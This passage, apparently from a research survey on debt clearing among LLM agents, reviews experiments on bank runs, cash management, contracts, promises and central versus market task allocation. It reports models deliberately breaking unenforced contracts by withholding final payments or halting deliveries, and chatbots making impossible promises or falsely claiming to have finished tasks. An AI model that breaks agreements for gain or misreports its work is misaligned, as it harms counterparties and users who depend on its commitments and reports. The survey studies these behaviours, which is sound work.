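Much of the agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise profit over many rounds, with no further advice, the agents changed their actions slowly and their behaviour depended on where they had started. In their example of the cooperative prompt, for a game of bidding for a shared resource, Yao and colleagues explain that all agents gain if they lower their bids together. They also advise the agent to signal with a low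 bid, match an opponent that does the same and punish one that takes advantage. The experiments show that LLM agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but are weak evidence that agents would discover one unaided.

X and Y face an easier problem than the Cournot players. Neither loses anything by switching first, and their best outcome is an equilibrium, so they would not need threats of punishment and their cooperation would not have to break down in the last round.

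Yao and colleagues model agents that care about their own payoffs and, with a weight θ, about other agents' payoffs. In the ring, the other agents receive 1 credit in total if the short loop clears and 9 if the long one does. Agent 1 therefore compares 1 + θ with 1 + 9θ, and any positive θ would lead it to choose the long loop. When the debts are 100 and 101, it compares 101 + 101θ with 100 + 900θ and chooses the long loop if θ is above 1/799.

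Agent 1 can act on this concern only if it knows the long loop exists. When Yao and colleagues let groups of agents see only the sum of everyone's actions, cooperation broke down, even though that sum was enough for the agents to work out their own payoffs. An agent in an obligation network may see only what its own debtors pay. A platform could describe the ring in agent 1's prompt and ask the agent to prefer the long loop, but the platform would need much of the information a central allocator needs.

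## Experiments with LLM agents in debt and contract settings

In the clearing game, a debtor that cannot pay everyone decides whom to pay first. Experiments with LLM agents have tested two related decisions. In some, the agents are creditors deciding whether to demand their money before the others do. In others, they are debtors that can pay in full but may gain by not paying.

### Creditors that can leave early

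Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in three financial games, using a simulator they call FRAIL. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and one each from the GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families.

In the bank run, 15 depositors have a total of 15 units in one bank. In each of 12 rounds, every remaining depositor can withdraw its money or leave it in. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, each worth 1.131 at the end but 0.85 if the bank sells it early. The bank fails once its cash and the final value of its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes the remaining depositors. With these numbers, it can survive withdrawals of up to 8.48 units in total.

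If nine units leave, the bank fails and each remaining unit gets back about 0.82. Staying therefore gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.18 if it fails. A depositor that could decide only once should stay only if it thought the bank had more than about a 61% chance of surviving. A depositor does best by matching the others when they all stay or all leave.

In the debt rollover game, a borrower owes 1 unit plus interest to each of eight creditors. Two claims fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose claim is due can collect it or extend the loan by one round, and a creditor that waits until round 7 receives 1.149. The borrower starts with 0.2 units of cash, and its first assets mature in round 4. Until then it can raise more cash only by selling assets at 70% of their face value. It defaults if two creditors collect before round 4.

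The third game is crowdfunding. Fifteen backers have 1 unit each, and a project can launch once they have pledged 14 units. A backer receives 1.15 if the project launches. Money earns 3% a round until the backer pledges it, so each backer would like the others to pledge first. If the project never launches, the backers get their pledges back.

Fu and colleagues measure welfare by adding up all players' final payoffs, W, and placing the total on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best:

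welfare = ( W − W_worst ) / ( W_best − W_worst )

In the bank run, the worst total is 13.939 and the best is 18.175, so even a complete run destroys less than a quarter of the value. This measure is closer to total surplus in a network with default costs than to total revenue, because the losses come from selling assets too early. Every failed bank run scores 0 because the bank then sells everything at 0.85, regardless of the order of withdrawals.

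### How often the agents failed

Each model played each game five times without any remedy, for 35 episodes per game. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only its own position and the totals from the previous round. The bank failed in 27 episodes (77%), the borrower defaulted in 29 (83%), and the crowdfunding project failed to launch in 8 (23%).

In the bank run, four of the seven models failed every time. The DeepSeek agents never failed, and their welfare score of 1 means they left their money in the bank. But DeepSeek failed all five debt rollovers, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in three of five. A model that coordinates well in one debt structure may therefore do badly in another.

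The way agents reported their decisions probably added to the failures. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator then drew the action at random. A depositor that answers 7% every round has a 58% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all 15 did this, the bank would lose 8.7 units on average, which is enough to break it. The depositors could not allow for this effect because Fu and colleagues did not tell them how many rounds there would be. But the effect cannot explain most of the failures, because without a remedy the average reported probability rose towards 53% as the game went on. Fu and colleagues suggest letting agents choose actions directly, but did not test this.

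They also set the main parameters so that uncoordinated agents would be likely to fail, which means a high failure rate is partly a result of the design. To check this, Fu and colleagues reran the games with four of the models under easier and harder conditions. The table shows the results for the bank run. Its second column follows from the published parameters, and its last column concerns coalitions of depositors, one of the remedies described below.

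| Conditions | Withdrawals the bank can survive, out of 15 | Welfare without a remedy | Welfare with coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 11.5 | 0.071 | 0.981 |
| Main | 8.5 | 0.044 | 0.747 |
| Harder | 3.7 | 0.000 | 0.728 |

Under the easier conditions, a bank could survive the withdrawal of three quarters of its deposits, yet 17 of 20 banks still failed. These four models did not include DeepSeek's, the one that had kept the bank open every time.

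FRAIL shows that LLM agents can settle in a bad equilibrium when a good one exists, but not that they would do so when choosing whom to pay. Its bank and borrower do not choose the order of payment, and there are no loops of debt, because every claim is on the same debtor. The bad outcome is also harder to leave than the one in the game between X and Y. X can try paying Y first without losing anything, whereas a depositor that stays while the others leave loses about 0.18 per unit. X and Y may therefore get stuck less often than the failure rates in FRAIL suggest.

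### Three ways of making commitments

Fu and colleagues tested three remedies. Each lets agents promise to leave their money in place, and the simulator then enforces the promise.

| Remedy | Who proposes it | Payment for committing | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid offers | The bank or borrower | A bonus if the debtor survives | None until the commitment ends |
| Debtor's agreement | The bank or borrower | None | One round's notice |
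| Creditors' coalition | The creditors | None | Advance notice, and no return |

In crowdfunding, the founder acts as the debtor and the backers as the creditors. The next table shows the results for the two debt games.

| | Bank runs survived, out of 35 | Bank run welfare | Rollovers repaid, out of 35 | Rollover welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8 | 0.215 | 6 | 0.168 |
| Paid offers | 19 | 0.507 | 18 | 0.514 |
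| Debtor's agreement | 25 | 0.615 | 22 | 0.627 |
| Creditors' coalition | 26 | 0.737 | 20 | 0.555 |

All three remedies produced large gains over the baseline in both games. The ranking of the two unpaid remedies, coalitions and agreements, is much less certain. In the bank run, coalitions saved only one more bank than agreements, and most of their lead in average welfare comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 0.988 with coalitions and 0.239 with agreements. In debt rollover, agreements had the higher average, but the DeepSeek agents failed all five times with agreements and succeeded four times out of five with coalitions. Each combination of model, game and remedy had only five episodes, so even five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

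Paid offers did worse partly because the bonuses count as debts. Each bonus the bank promises brings it closer to insolvency, so it made few offers and secured commitments for only 8.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 for agreements and 11.9 for coalitions. In crowdfunding, paid offers led to the most launches, 34 out of 35, compared with 30 for each of the other remedies and 27 without one. But projects launched sooner with coalitions, in round 1.3 on average compared with round 3.3 for paid offers, so the backers' money sat idle for less time and welfare was higher.

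Commitments limit how much money can leave the bank. If 6.52 of the 15 units are committed, at most 8.48 can be withdrawn, and the bank is safe for as long as those commitments last. The coalitions had committed 6.35 units on average in the first round. This limit helps to explain why, across the experiment, episodes with more than 45% of the money committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Commitments also remove the risk that an agent who reports a small probability of withdrawing will actually withdraw.

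The second effect is on the agents that have not committed. In bank runs with coalitions, these agents put their probability of withdrawing at about 20%, compared with the 53% it approached without a remedy. One Claude depositor gave 5%, citing the 5.604 units that others had committed and the lack of withdrawals. But the remedies also gave agents fresher information, and Fu and colleagues did not test its effect separately from that of the commitments.

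None of these experiments tests central assignment. Even in the debtor's agreement, depositors can refuse the bank's request, and the simulator enforces commitments without deciding who should make them. A central body that could forbid early withdrawals would reach a welfare of 1 in the bank run by construction, because all the assets would reach maturity. That would be little evidence for central assignment, because no depositor in the game needs its money before the end. An AI agent that needed its credits to finish a job would lose something by waiting.

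All the agents in an episode ran on the same model. A real network would probably mix models, and it is unclear whether that would help. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI agents to be good at tasks where they must all choose the same action. Mixing models could weaken this advantage, but it could also place a few agents that tend to stay among others that tend to withdraw. Seven depositors with 1 unit each that behaved as DeepSeek's did would be enough to save the bank if they stayed while the other eight left, but FRAIL did not test them in that situation.

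### Other simulated depositors

How prone LLM agents seem to runs depends partly on what they are compared with. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared them with Q-learning programs. The Q-learners coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs. The LLMs were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. This result is compatible with the high failure rates in FRAIL, because FRAIL did not include Q-learners.

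Other studies use language models as stand-ins for people. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the role of depositors who read one another's posts on a social network. They first compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment who chose between a fragile bank with high returns and a safer one with lower returns. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, both the model and the people moved towards the safer bank, but the model's choices varied less than the people's. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model less sensitive to the danger.

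Rajan and Ruaño then simulated the crisis of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. In the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones, whose deposits were protected. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the bank's decline, so the simulation does not show that the depositors would have started the run themselves. *Bank Run, Interrupted* also uses a language model to represent members of the public, who see an alarming viral post and then a message from their bank. Even if the models in these simulations imitate frightened people well, they may be a poor guide to how an AI agent would manage its own credits.

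### One competent agent is not a payment system

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested a task closer to choosing whom to pay. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager in three short scenarios and ran each one ten times.

| Situation | Usual decision | Runs with that decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both payments | 10 |
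| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, 90% chance of receiving $2 now, 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | Send $1 and delay $2 | 9 |
| Buy cash in advance at a cost of 1.5%, with likely payments in both directions over two periods | Buy $5 | 8 |

The third decision is sensible because, if the expected payments arrive, $5 is just enough to make the first payment on time and an urgent payment of $10 in the next period. Aldasoro and Desai describe the second decision as not fully optimal, because it neither keeps all the cash nor makes full use of the money that is likely to arrive.

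The first decision hardly changed when the urgent payment became less likely. At a probability of 1%, the agent still delayed both small payments in all ten runs, and at 0.1% it did so in seven. The prompt did not give the cost of a delay, so there is no way to calculate whether this much caution was justified.

In a separate test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in an online form with questions of the same kind. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client whose payments are usually between $1 million and $5 million, the agent tended to ask for a human to step in. Such checks would be useful to a platform, but they do not depend on what other agents are doing.

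Suppose two agents are both as cautious as the one in the first scenario. Each has $10 and owes the other two payments of $1. Each holds back the $2 it owes in case it has to make an urgent payment of $10. Both debts are now late, although if both agents had paid, each would have received $2 back and still had $10. The agents are delaying payments they can make, as banks do in *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks*.

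Neither agent in this example can be blamed for a poor decision, since neither knows what the other will do. Testing each agent alone would reveal no fault in either. Aldasoro and Desai note that their agent considered only its own costs and risks, and they leave interaction between agents to future research. To test for this problem, a platform would have to run its agents together, with each agent's payments becoming another's income.

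### Agents that break contracts they could keep

In the clearing game, the no-fraud constraint requires an agent to pay out what it has until it has settled its debts. Experiments on contracts show what LLM agents do without such a constraint. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer and a supplier that agree on a series of deliveries and then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of the weeks and the supplier delivers in the other five. Nobody enforces the contract. In the main version, the supplier is a caterer that buys ingredients at changing prices, some of which may spoil.

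When the agents negotiated their own contracts, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but they often took on obligations that were hard to meet. Only 77.4% of the contracts had at least a 95% chance of being fully carried out if both parties tried to comply. In 15.1%, at least one side would have done better without a deal. The agents rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong unless the prompt encouraged them to. In an obligation network, contracts like these would leave some agents unable to deliver even if every agent were honest.

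Sajja and colleagues tested honesty separately, using 180 ready-made contracts so that poor negotiation could not affect the results. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played against simple programs, including one that keeps the contract for as long as the other side does. Against that program, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

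GPT-5.6 Sol as customer had the highest rate of breaking contracts. It typically waited until it had received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. Its average score was 366.1, compared with 343.8 for a program that followed the same contracts, so breaking them raised its score by about 6%. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke 41.7% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16.1%. Even the program that always tried to comply failed in 2.8% of cases because it sometimes could not deliver.

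The breaches were about as common when a contract had a 95% chance of being feasible as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty does not explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with help from a language model, classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' as deliberate. In one example, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

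The prompts told the agents only to maximise their own utility. An agent that skips the last payment is following that instruction, since the game then ends and nobody can punish it. When Sajja and colleagues added to the prompt either a ban on breaking the contract first or a statement that the parties would deal with each other again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers lost most of the advantage they had gained from breaches, and suppliers earned substantially less than the program that complied. An owner who judges an agent by its profit would therefore have a reason to leave these additions out.

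The results carry over, at least broadly, to debts of computing services. Breaches remained common in another version with the same underlying rules, where the supplier uses processors and memory to provide fine-tuning, model hosting and inference to an AI start-up.

The clearing theorems assume that an agent wants to maximise its total assets, including the credits it passes on to creditors, but the customers in the experiments of Sajja and colleagues are scored on what they keep. An agent scored this way gains from every payment it can avoid, even if a central allocator tells it whom to pay. To ensure payment, the platform would have to deduct the money from the agent's account.

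### Contracts that enforce themselves

Some experiments compare promises with contracts that execute automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player board game. Each player tries to cross a four-by-four board and must give up a red chip to enter a red square or a blue chip to enter a blue one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, so they often need each other's help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

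In the main version, players cannot hand over chips directly. A player can only promise to pay for a certain number of the other's moves later. Each promise is a small debt that falls due when the other player reaches a square of the right colour. Breaking it saves a chip, which is worth 5 points if the player finishes. The table shows how often each model failed to pay when the other player, run by the same model, called on a promise.

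| Model | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% |

A lack of chips may explain some of these failures, but probably few, because the shortest route takes only six moves and each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour. All six models are now old, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current agents. The range matters more, because on a platform with many owners an agent might deal with one partner that nearly always pays and another that hardly ever does.

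Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into code that listed which player would pay for which squares. The game made these payments automatically, and a player without the chips to pay scored zero. Average joint reward, as a share of the maximum, rose from 0.77 without a contract to 0.89.

In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and each turn a language model read the whole negotiation to decide whether the agreement covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 46% of games with this kind of contract, compared with 79% with a contract in code and 61% without a contract.

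The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. Players with a contract in ordinary language made about half as many of these deals as players with the other kind, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed. A vague record of debts can therefore do harm even if nobody breaks a promise. A platform that recorded each debt as an amount, a debtor and a creditor would avoid this problem and have the data that central allocation requires.

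On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average reward was 68% higher with a contract enforced in code, while the stronger player's reward did not change significantly. Agents with few debts and plenty of credits might therefore see little reason to join such a scheme.

### Promises nobody can keep

An agent can also take on an obligation it has no means of meeting. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that cannot act until the user writes again. They sent 293 requests for later action to four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) and varied the tools available to them.

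When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of these promised something impossible, and the rest, 8.7% of all replies, claimed the model had already done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, mainly because it more often replied that it could not help. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

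Even when models had a scheduler, they still made some promises without using it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, this happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler for the small models and 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table shows the change in percentage points. A wrongful refusal occurs when the model declines a request it could have carried out, so a model without tools cannot make one.

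| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the model's limits in the prompt | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling a model about its limits helped it stop promising the impossible, but did not make it use the tool it had. Rewriting replies worked best overall, although it too removed empty promises without turning them into real ones.

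The agents in this study made their promises to human users. If agents made such promises to one another, the effect on central allocation could be serious. An empty promise to deliver a task would create a debt that exists only in the centre's records, even if the agent did not intend to deceive. In the ring of ten, one such debt is enough to reduce revenue to 0.

A platform could refuse to record a promised task unless the debtor had already reserved the tools or processor time to carry it out. Tang and colleagues apply a similar test by checking whether a reply comes with the necessary tool call. Their automatic checker found 92% of the failures that human annotators identified, but about three in ten of the replies it flagged were acceptable. A platform that relied on such a checker would keep most empty promises out of its records, but it would also reject some promises that the agents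 could have kept.

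## Experiments comparing central and decentralised assignment

The central allocator in the clearing theorems decides which debts each agent pays. A platform that checks promises before recording them does a different job. Many experiments compare central and decentralised control of LLM agents, but the central controller usually checks the agents' work or matches tasks to the agents best able to do them.

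Better checking or matching would not help the ring of ten, because agent 1 makes no mistake when it pays agent 10 first and every agent is equally able to pass on a credit. Gains from either therefore don't support the theorem that a maximum circulation gives the highest revenue.

### Checking for errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and their answers are joined together. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task and checks the other agents' results, and a hybrid team also allows some direct discussion among those agents. The study used nine models and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave each kind of team about the same total number of reasoning tokens.

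| | Success rate | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification in work records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, so it does not show that a centre cuts wrong answers to a quarter of what independent agents produce. When Kim and colleagues compare the shares of failed tasks, the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply factors of 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. In the study's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

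Independent teams are also a poor baseline for judging the effect of a centre, because no agent in them checks another's work. Decentralised teams also lack a centre, but their members check one another, and they succeeded slightly more often than centralised teams.

The type of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, the success rate was 34.9% for single agents, 60.9% for decentralised teams and 63.1% for centralised ones. In a planning game, it was 56.8% for single agents, 33.2% for decentralised teams and 28.2% for centralised ones. Financial research divides easily into parts that agents can do at the same time. In the game, a single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

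The orchestrator had to know the task and read its workers' reports, but a central allocator of debts needs much more information. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded in more than about 45% of tasks, so stronger models may gain even less from a team on the same tasks.

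### Whether agents know what they can do

To match tasks to agents, a centre needs to know what each agent is good at. A market could do without this knowledge if agents knew their own abilities and bid accordingly. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software repairs and the number of tokens they would need. Three of the models were equally successful, but their estimates differed widely.

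| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from simulated auctions, in which a model won a task if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1. A model that failed lost $2. If it expected to succeed with probability p at a token cost of c, its break-even bid was

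b = ( c + 2(1 − p) ) / p

Without token costs, the average stated chances of success imply a bid of $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's bid is higher than any price on offer. Both would have bid $0.48 with accurate estimates, so Gemini won most of its auctions because it was overconfident.

Fradkin and Krishnan also made the most direct comparison of a market with a central router. The same six models attempted 50 repairs, with up to two attempts per repair, the second by a different model. In the market, the models' bids and stated chances of success determined which model got each task. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which was given task descriptions, the names of the available models, hints about their costs and summaries of their reputations.

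| Assignment method | Repairs completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market in which models knew their past record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 for every attempt | 24 |

The router beat the second market run by four repairs, but the two market runs differed by six despite nominally identical set-ups. The experiment is too small to show whether the router or the market is better. Telling models their past success rates may have helped the market as much as a router would, but a platform would first have to record those rates.

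### Markets with trained bidders

Training can teach agents when to bid. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. One agent specialised in gathering wood, one in mining and one in crafting. The highest bidder acted at each turn. To train the bids, the system went back to an earlier turn, let the second-highest bidder act instead, and compared the rewards that followed.

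The trained agents earned an average reward of 41.5. They earned 27.2 with the same trained actions but untrained bids, and the best of three other ways of choosing who acts averaged 25.4. Each average has a standard error of about 5, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison did not include a central dispatcher trained on the same task. The agents needed no central view while playing, but their training relied on rewinding the game, which a platform could do only in simulation.

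In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an agent buys an unfinished task, adds to it and auctions the result to the next agent, until one of them submits an answer and collects the reward. The language models stay fixed, and a small neural network learns how much each agent should bid. In one test, agents with access to different document collections answered research questions. The baseline was a central agent that searched and reasoned by itself.

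| Method | Success rate | Cost per task, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent, same model as the market | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Central agent, stronger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Market trained with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market trained with PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 |

Mirror descent raises an agent's bids after a loss and lowers them after a win. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, compares each profit with the agent's past average. As competition reduced profits, even winning bids earned less than that average, so PPO penalised them and the agents learned to bid too little. The training method therefore determined whether the market beat a central agent using the same model.

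The market also relied on a central assessor, a language model that scored each agent's relevance to the task from 0 to 10 before the bidding. The assessor accounted for almost half the cost of the better market. In a mathematics test where agents had to decide when further work was worthwhile, the market solved 74.8% of problems and a central router working from a prompt solved 72.6%. On questions that required two sources, the market and a central agent using the same model both scored about 85%.

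Gemp and colleagues found that such markets collapse when each step has only one buyer. In a simulated translation chain, a lone buyer had no reason to bid more than the minimum, so the seller could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. That left the agent before it with fewer buyers, and eventually nobody could afford to translate anything. With two competitors for each translation, markets trained with mirror descent or PPO kept working, and with four, all the bidding methods succeeded.

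The agents in this collapse owe one another nothing, so changing the order of payment could not have saved them. The collapse looks like a chain of defaults because each agent's loss of income ruins its supplier.

### Why auctions lose less than clearing

Strategic bidding wastes some value even when agents know their abilities. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which agents bid to answer a user's prompt and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them to make a profit, so the agent that values it most may lose. Earlier theorems show that any equilibrium keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable welfare. The best welfare is therefore at most 1.58 times that of the worst equilibrium, whereas the corresponding ratio in the clearing game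 has no upper limit.

There must be some limit to the loss from bidding. Suppose a prompt is worth 10 credits to the best agent, which can always bid 5. Either it wins and makes a profit of 5, or another agent has bid at least 5 and pays that to the platform. Since no agent in an equilibrium can gain by changing its bid, profits and payments must together be worth at least 5, half the best possible value. X has no such option in the clearing game, because paying Y first brings X nothing unless Y switches as well.

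Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition reduces the loss further. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the expected best value, an equilibrium keeps at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best welfare, which is 82% when α is one half. The guarantee is 86.5% if agents' values are independent of one another. In simulations based on the results of real models, losses were often much smaller than these limits allow. The platform needs to know only the bids, so there may be little for a central matcher to add when several agents are almost equally good.

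### Routing tasks with local information

Agents can also pass tasks along without prices. In the system that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, propose, each agent compares its backlog and past success rate with those of its neighbours. Write B for the number of tasks waiting or in progress and q for the success rate at a given type of task. The score for passing a task from agent i to agent j is

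Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V ( qⱼ − qᵢ )

where V sets the importance of ability. Agent i passes the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1. If V is 80 and j succeeds 25 percentage points more often, i keeps sending tasks to j until j's backlog is 19 tasks longer than its own.

Huang and colleagues tested this with one agent from each of three small model families. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 44.3% when the agents considered only backlogs and 73.6% when V was 80. Almost all of the gain came from sending work to the best agent, which produced about 99% of the final answers at that setting. Across three sets of questions, the mixed team averaged 66.5%, compared with 57.8% for AgentNet, another decentralised system. A team of three copies of the best model averaged 66.1%, so good routing kept the weaker agents from lowering accuracy, but they contributed little.

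The system also completed between 4.7 and 22.7 times as many tasks a minute as AgentNet, which handles one task at a time. The baselines did not include a central router. Every agent was a neighbour of every other, so the "local" information covered the whole team. The success rates came from practice questions with known answers. An agent in a large obligation network would usually know much less than these agents did.

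### Dividing a central budget

A central body may have to divide money among several stages of one job. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, ask a language model how many tokens each stage would need to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential quality. From the answers they fit a curve for the quality that stage i produces with a budget of xᵢ:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ ( 1 − e^(−bᵢxᵢ) )

Here aᵢ is the highest quality the stage can reach and bᵢ is how fast it gets there. In the simpler of two versions, an algorithm maximises the sum of the stages' qualities by dividing the money so that one more cent would add the same quality at every stage that receives any.

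For example, suppose two stages can each reach a quality of 1. Each dollar spent on the first stage halves its gap to that limit, but it takes two dollars to halve the gap at the second. With $1 to spend, the algorithm gives it all to the first stage. With $7, it gives $3 to the first stage and $4 to the second, because the first is by then close to its limit.

On 150 programming tasks with half the usual budget, the better version kept 94.4% of the quality achieved with unlimited spending, compared with 88.1% when a language model divided the money directly. Both methods are central, so the experiment cannot show whether a centre is needed. Dividing the money in proportion to each stage's usual spending did nearly as well as the better version but required records of earlier runs. On a question-answering task, an equal split did just as well.

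Asking for the estimates used the equivalent of about a third of the budget, which Hamri and Talgam-Cohen did not deduct in the main results. When they did, the method kept an advantage at 80% of the usual budget. At half the usual budget, its advantage in question answering was no longer significant. A platform with many small jobs could therefore spend more on planning than it saves.

The method also assumes that each extra cent adds less value than the one before. A task that is worthless until finished breaks this assumption. So does a loop of debts, because the value of a credit sent into it depends on whether every agent in the loop passes the credit on.

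### A learned regulator in a debt network

Detering and colleagues train a regulator in an actual debt network, where it injects capital into solvent banks before a fall in asset prices can make them fail. Each unit of capital costs the regulator 4/3 and adds 1 to a bank's net worth, so an injection is worthwhile only if it prevents losses of more than a third of its size. Insolvent banks lose 20% of their assets, and preventing a default can avoid that loss.

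The table compares policies in networks of 200 banks. A score closer to zero is better. The figures for the learned policies are medians over ten training runs.

| Policy | Score | Capital injected | Insolvent banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injections | −56.7 | 0 | 184.5 |
| Maximum budget in equal shares | −101.7 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Everything to the bank with the largest shortfall | −250.5 | 472 | 145.4 |
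| Standard neural network | −57.5 | 925 | 59.2 |
| Network-based policy, basic training | −45.9 | 1,050 | 10.4 |
| Network-based policy, improved training | −32.7 | 325 | 46.5 |

The policy with the best score left about 46 banks insolvent, while equal shares saved them all but cost much more. A central allocator's success therefore depends on its goal. When Detering and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each new default, the policy with improved training injected 392 units and left about 17 banks insolvent.

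Much of the gain came from choosing how much to spend. With basic training, the policy learned to give roughly equal shares to all solvent banks. It learned to favour particular banks only with the improved training. Some training runs failed completely because the policy chose a budget but gave every bank a share of zero, so it paid for capital that no bank received.

Simple rules sometimes did better than learned policies in networks of ten banks. When one bank owed money to all the others, giving everything to the bank with the largest shortfall scored −0.9, compared with −2.5 for the policy with basic training. In a network with three closely connected central banks, the learned policy did better, scoring −0.8 against −1.3.

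The regulator needed extensive information, including every bank's assets, its debts inside and outside the network, and whether it had defaulted. Dividing the budget required less information than setting its size. One of the best policies used only information about each bank's direct debtors and creditors to divide the budget, but used connections up to four steps away to set its size.

Neither this regulator nor FRAIL's debtor-led agreements change the order of payment. Researchers could test central assignment by keeping the amount of money fixed and having a learned policy set each insolvent agent's payment thresholds. The baseline would be debtors that learn to set their own thresholds.

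A learned policy would be most useful where finding the best payments is NP-hard, for example under contract-level priorities. In small networks, researchers could find the best payments by checking every possible order, then compare the policy's payments with them.

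## What working payment and clearing systems show

Central assignment can help only if agents owe one another more than they can pay. Most deployed AI agents do not seem to, because the most widely used payment protocol for agents settles each purchase at once with money the agent's owner has deposited in advance. But firms owe one another a great deal, and Slovenia and Romania have cancelled loops of trade debt centrally for many years. Their records show how much debt lies in loops and what a central body needs in order to cancel it.

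### How an agent pays

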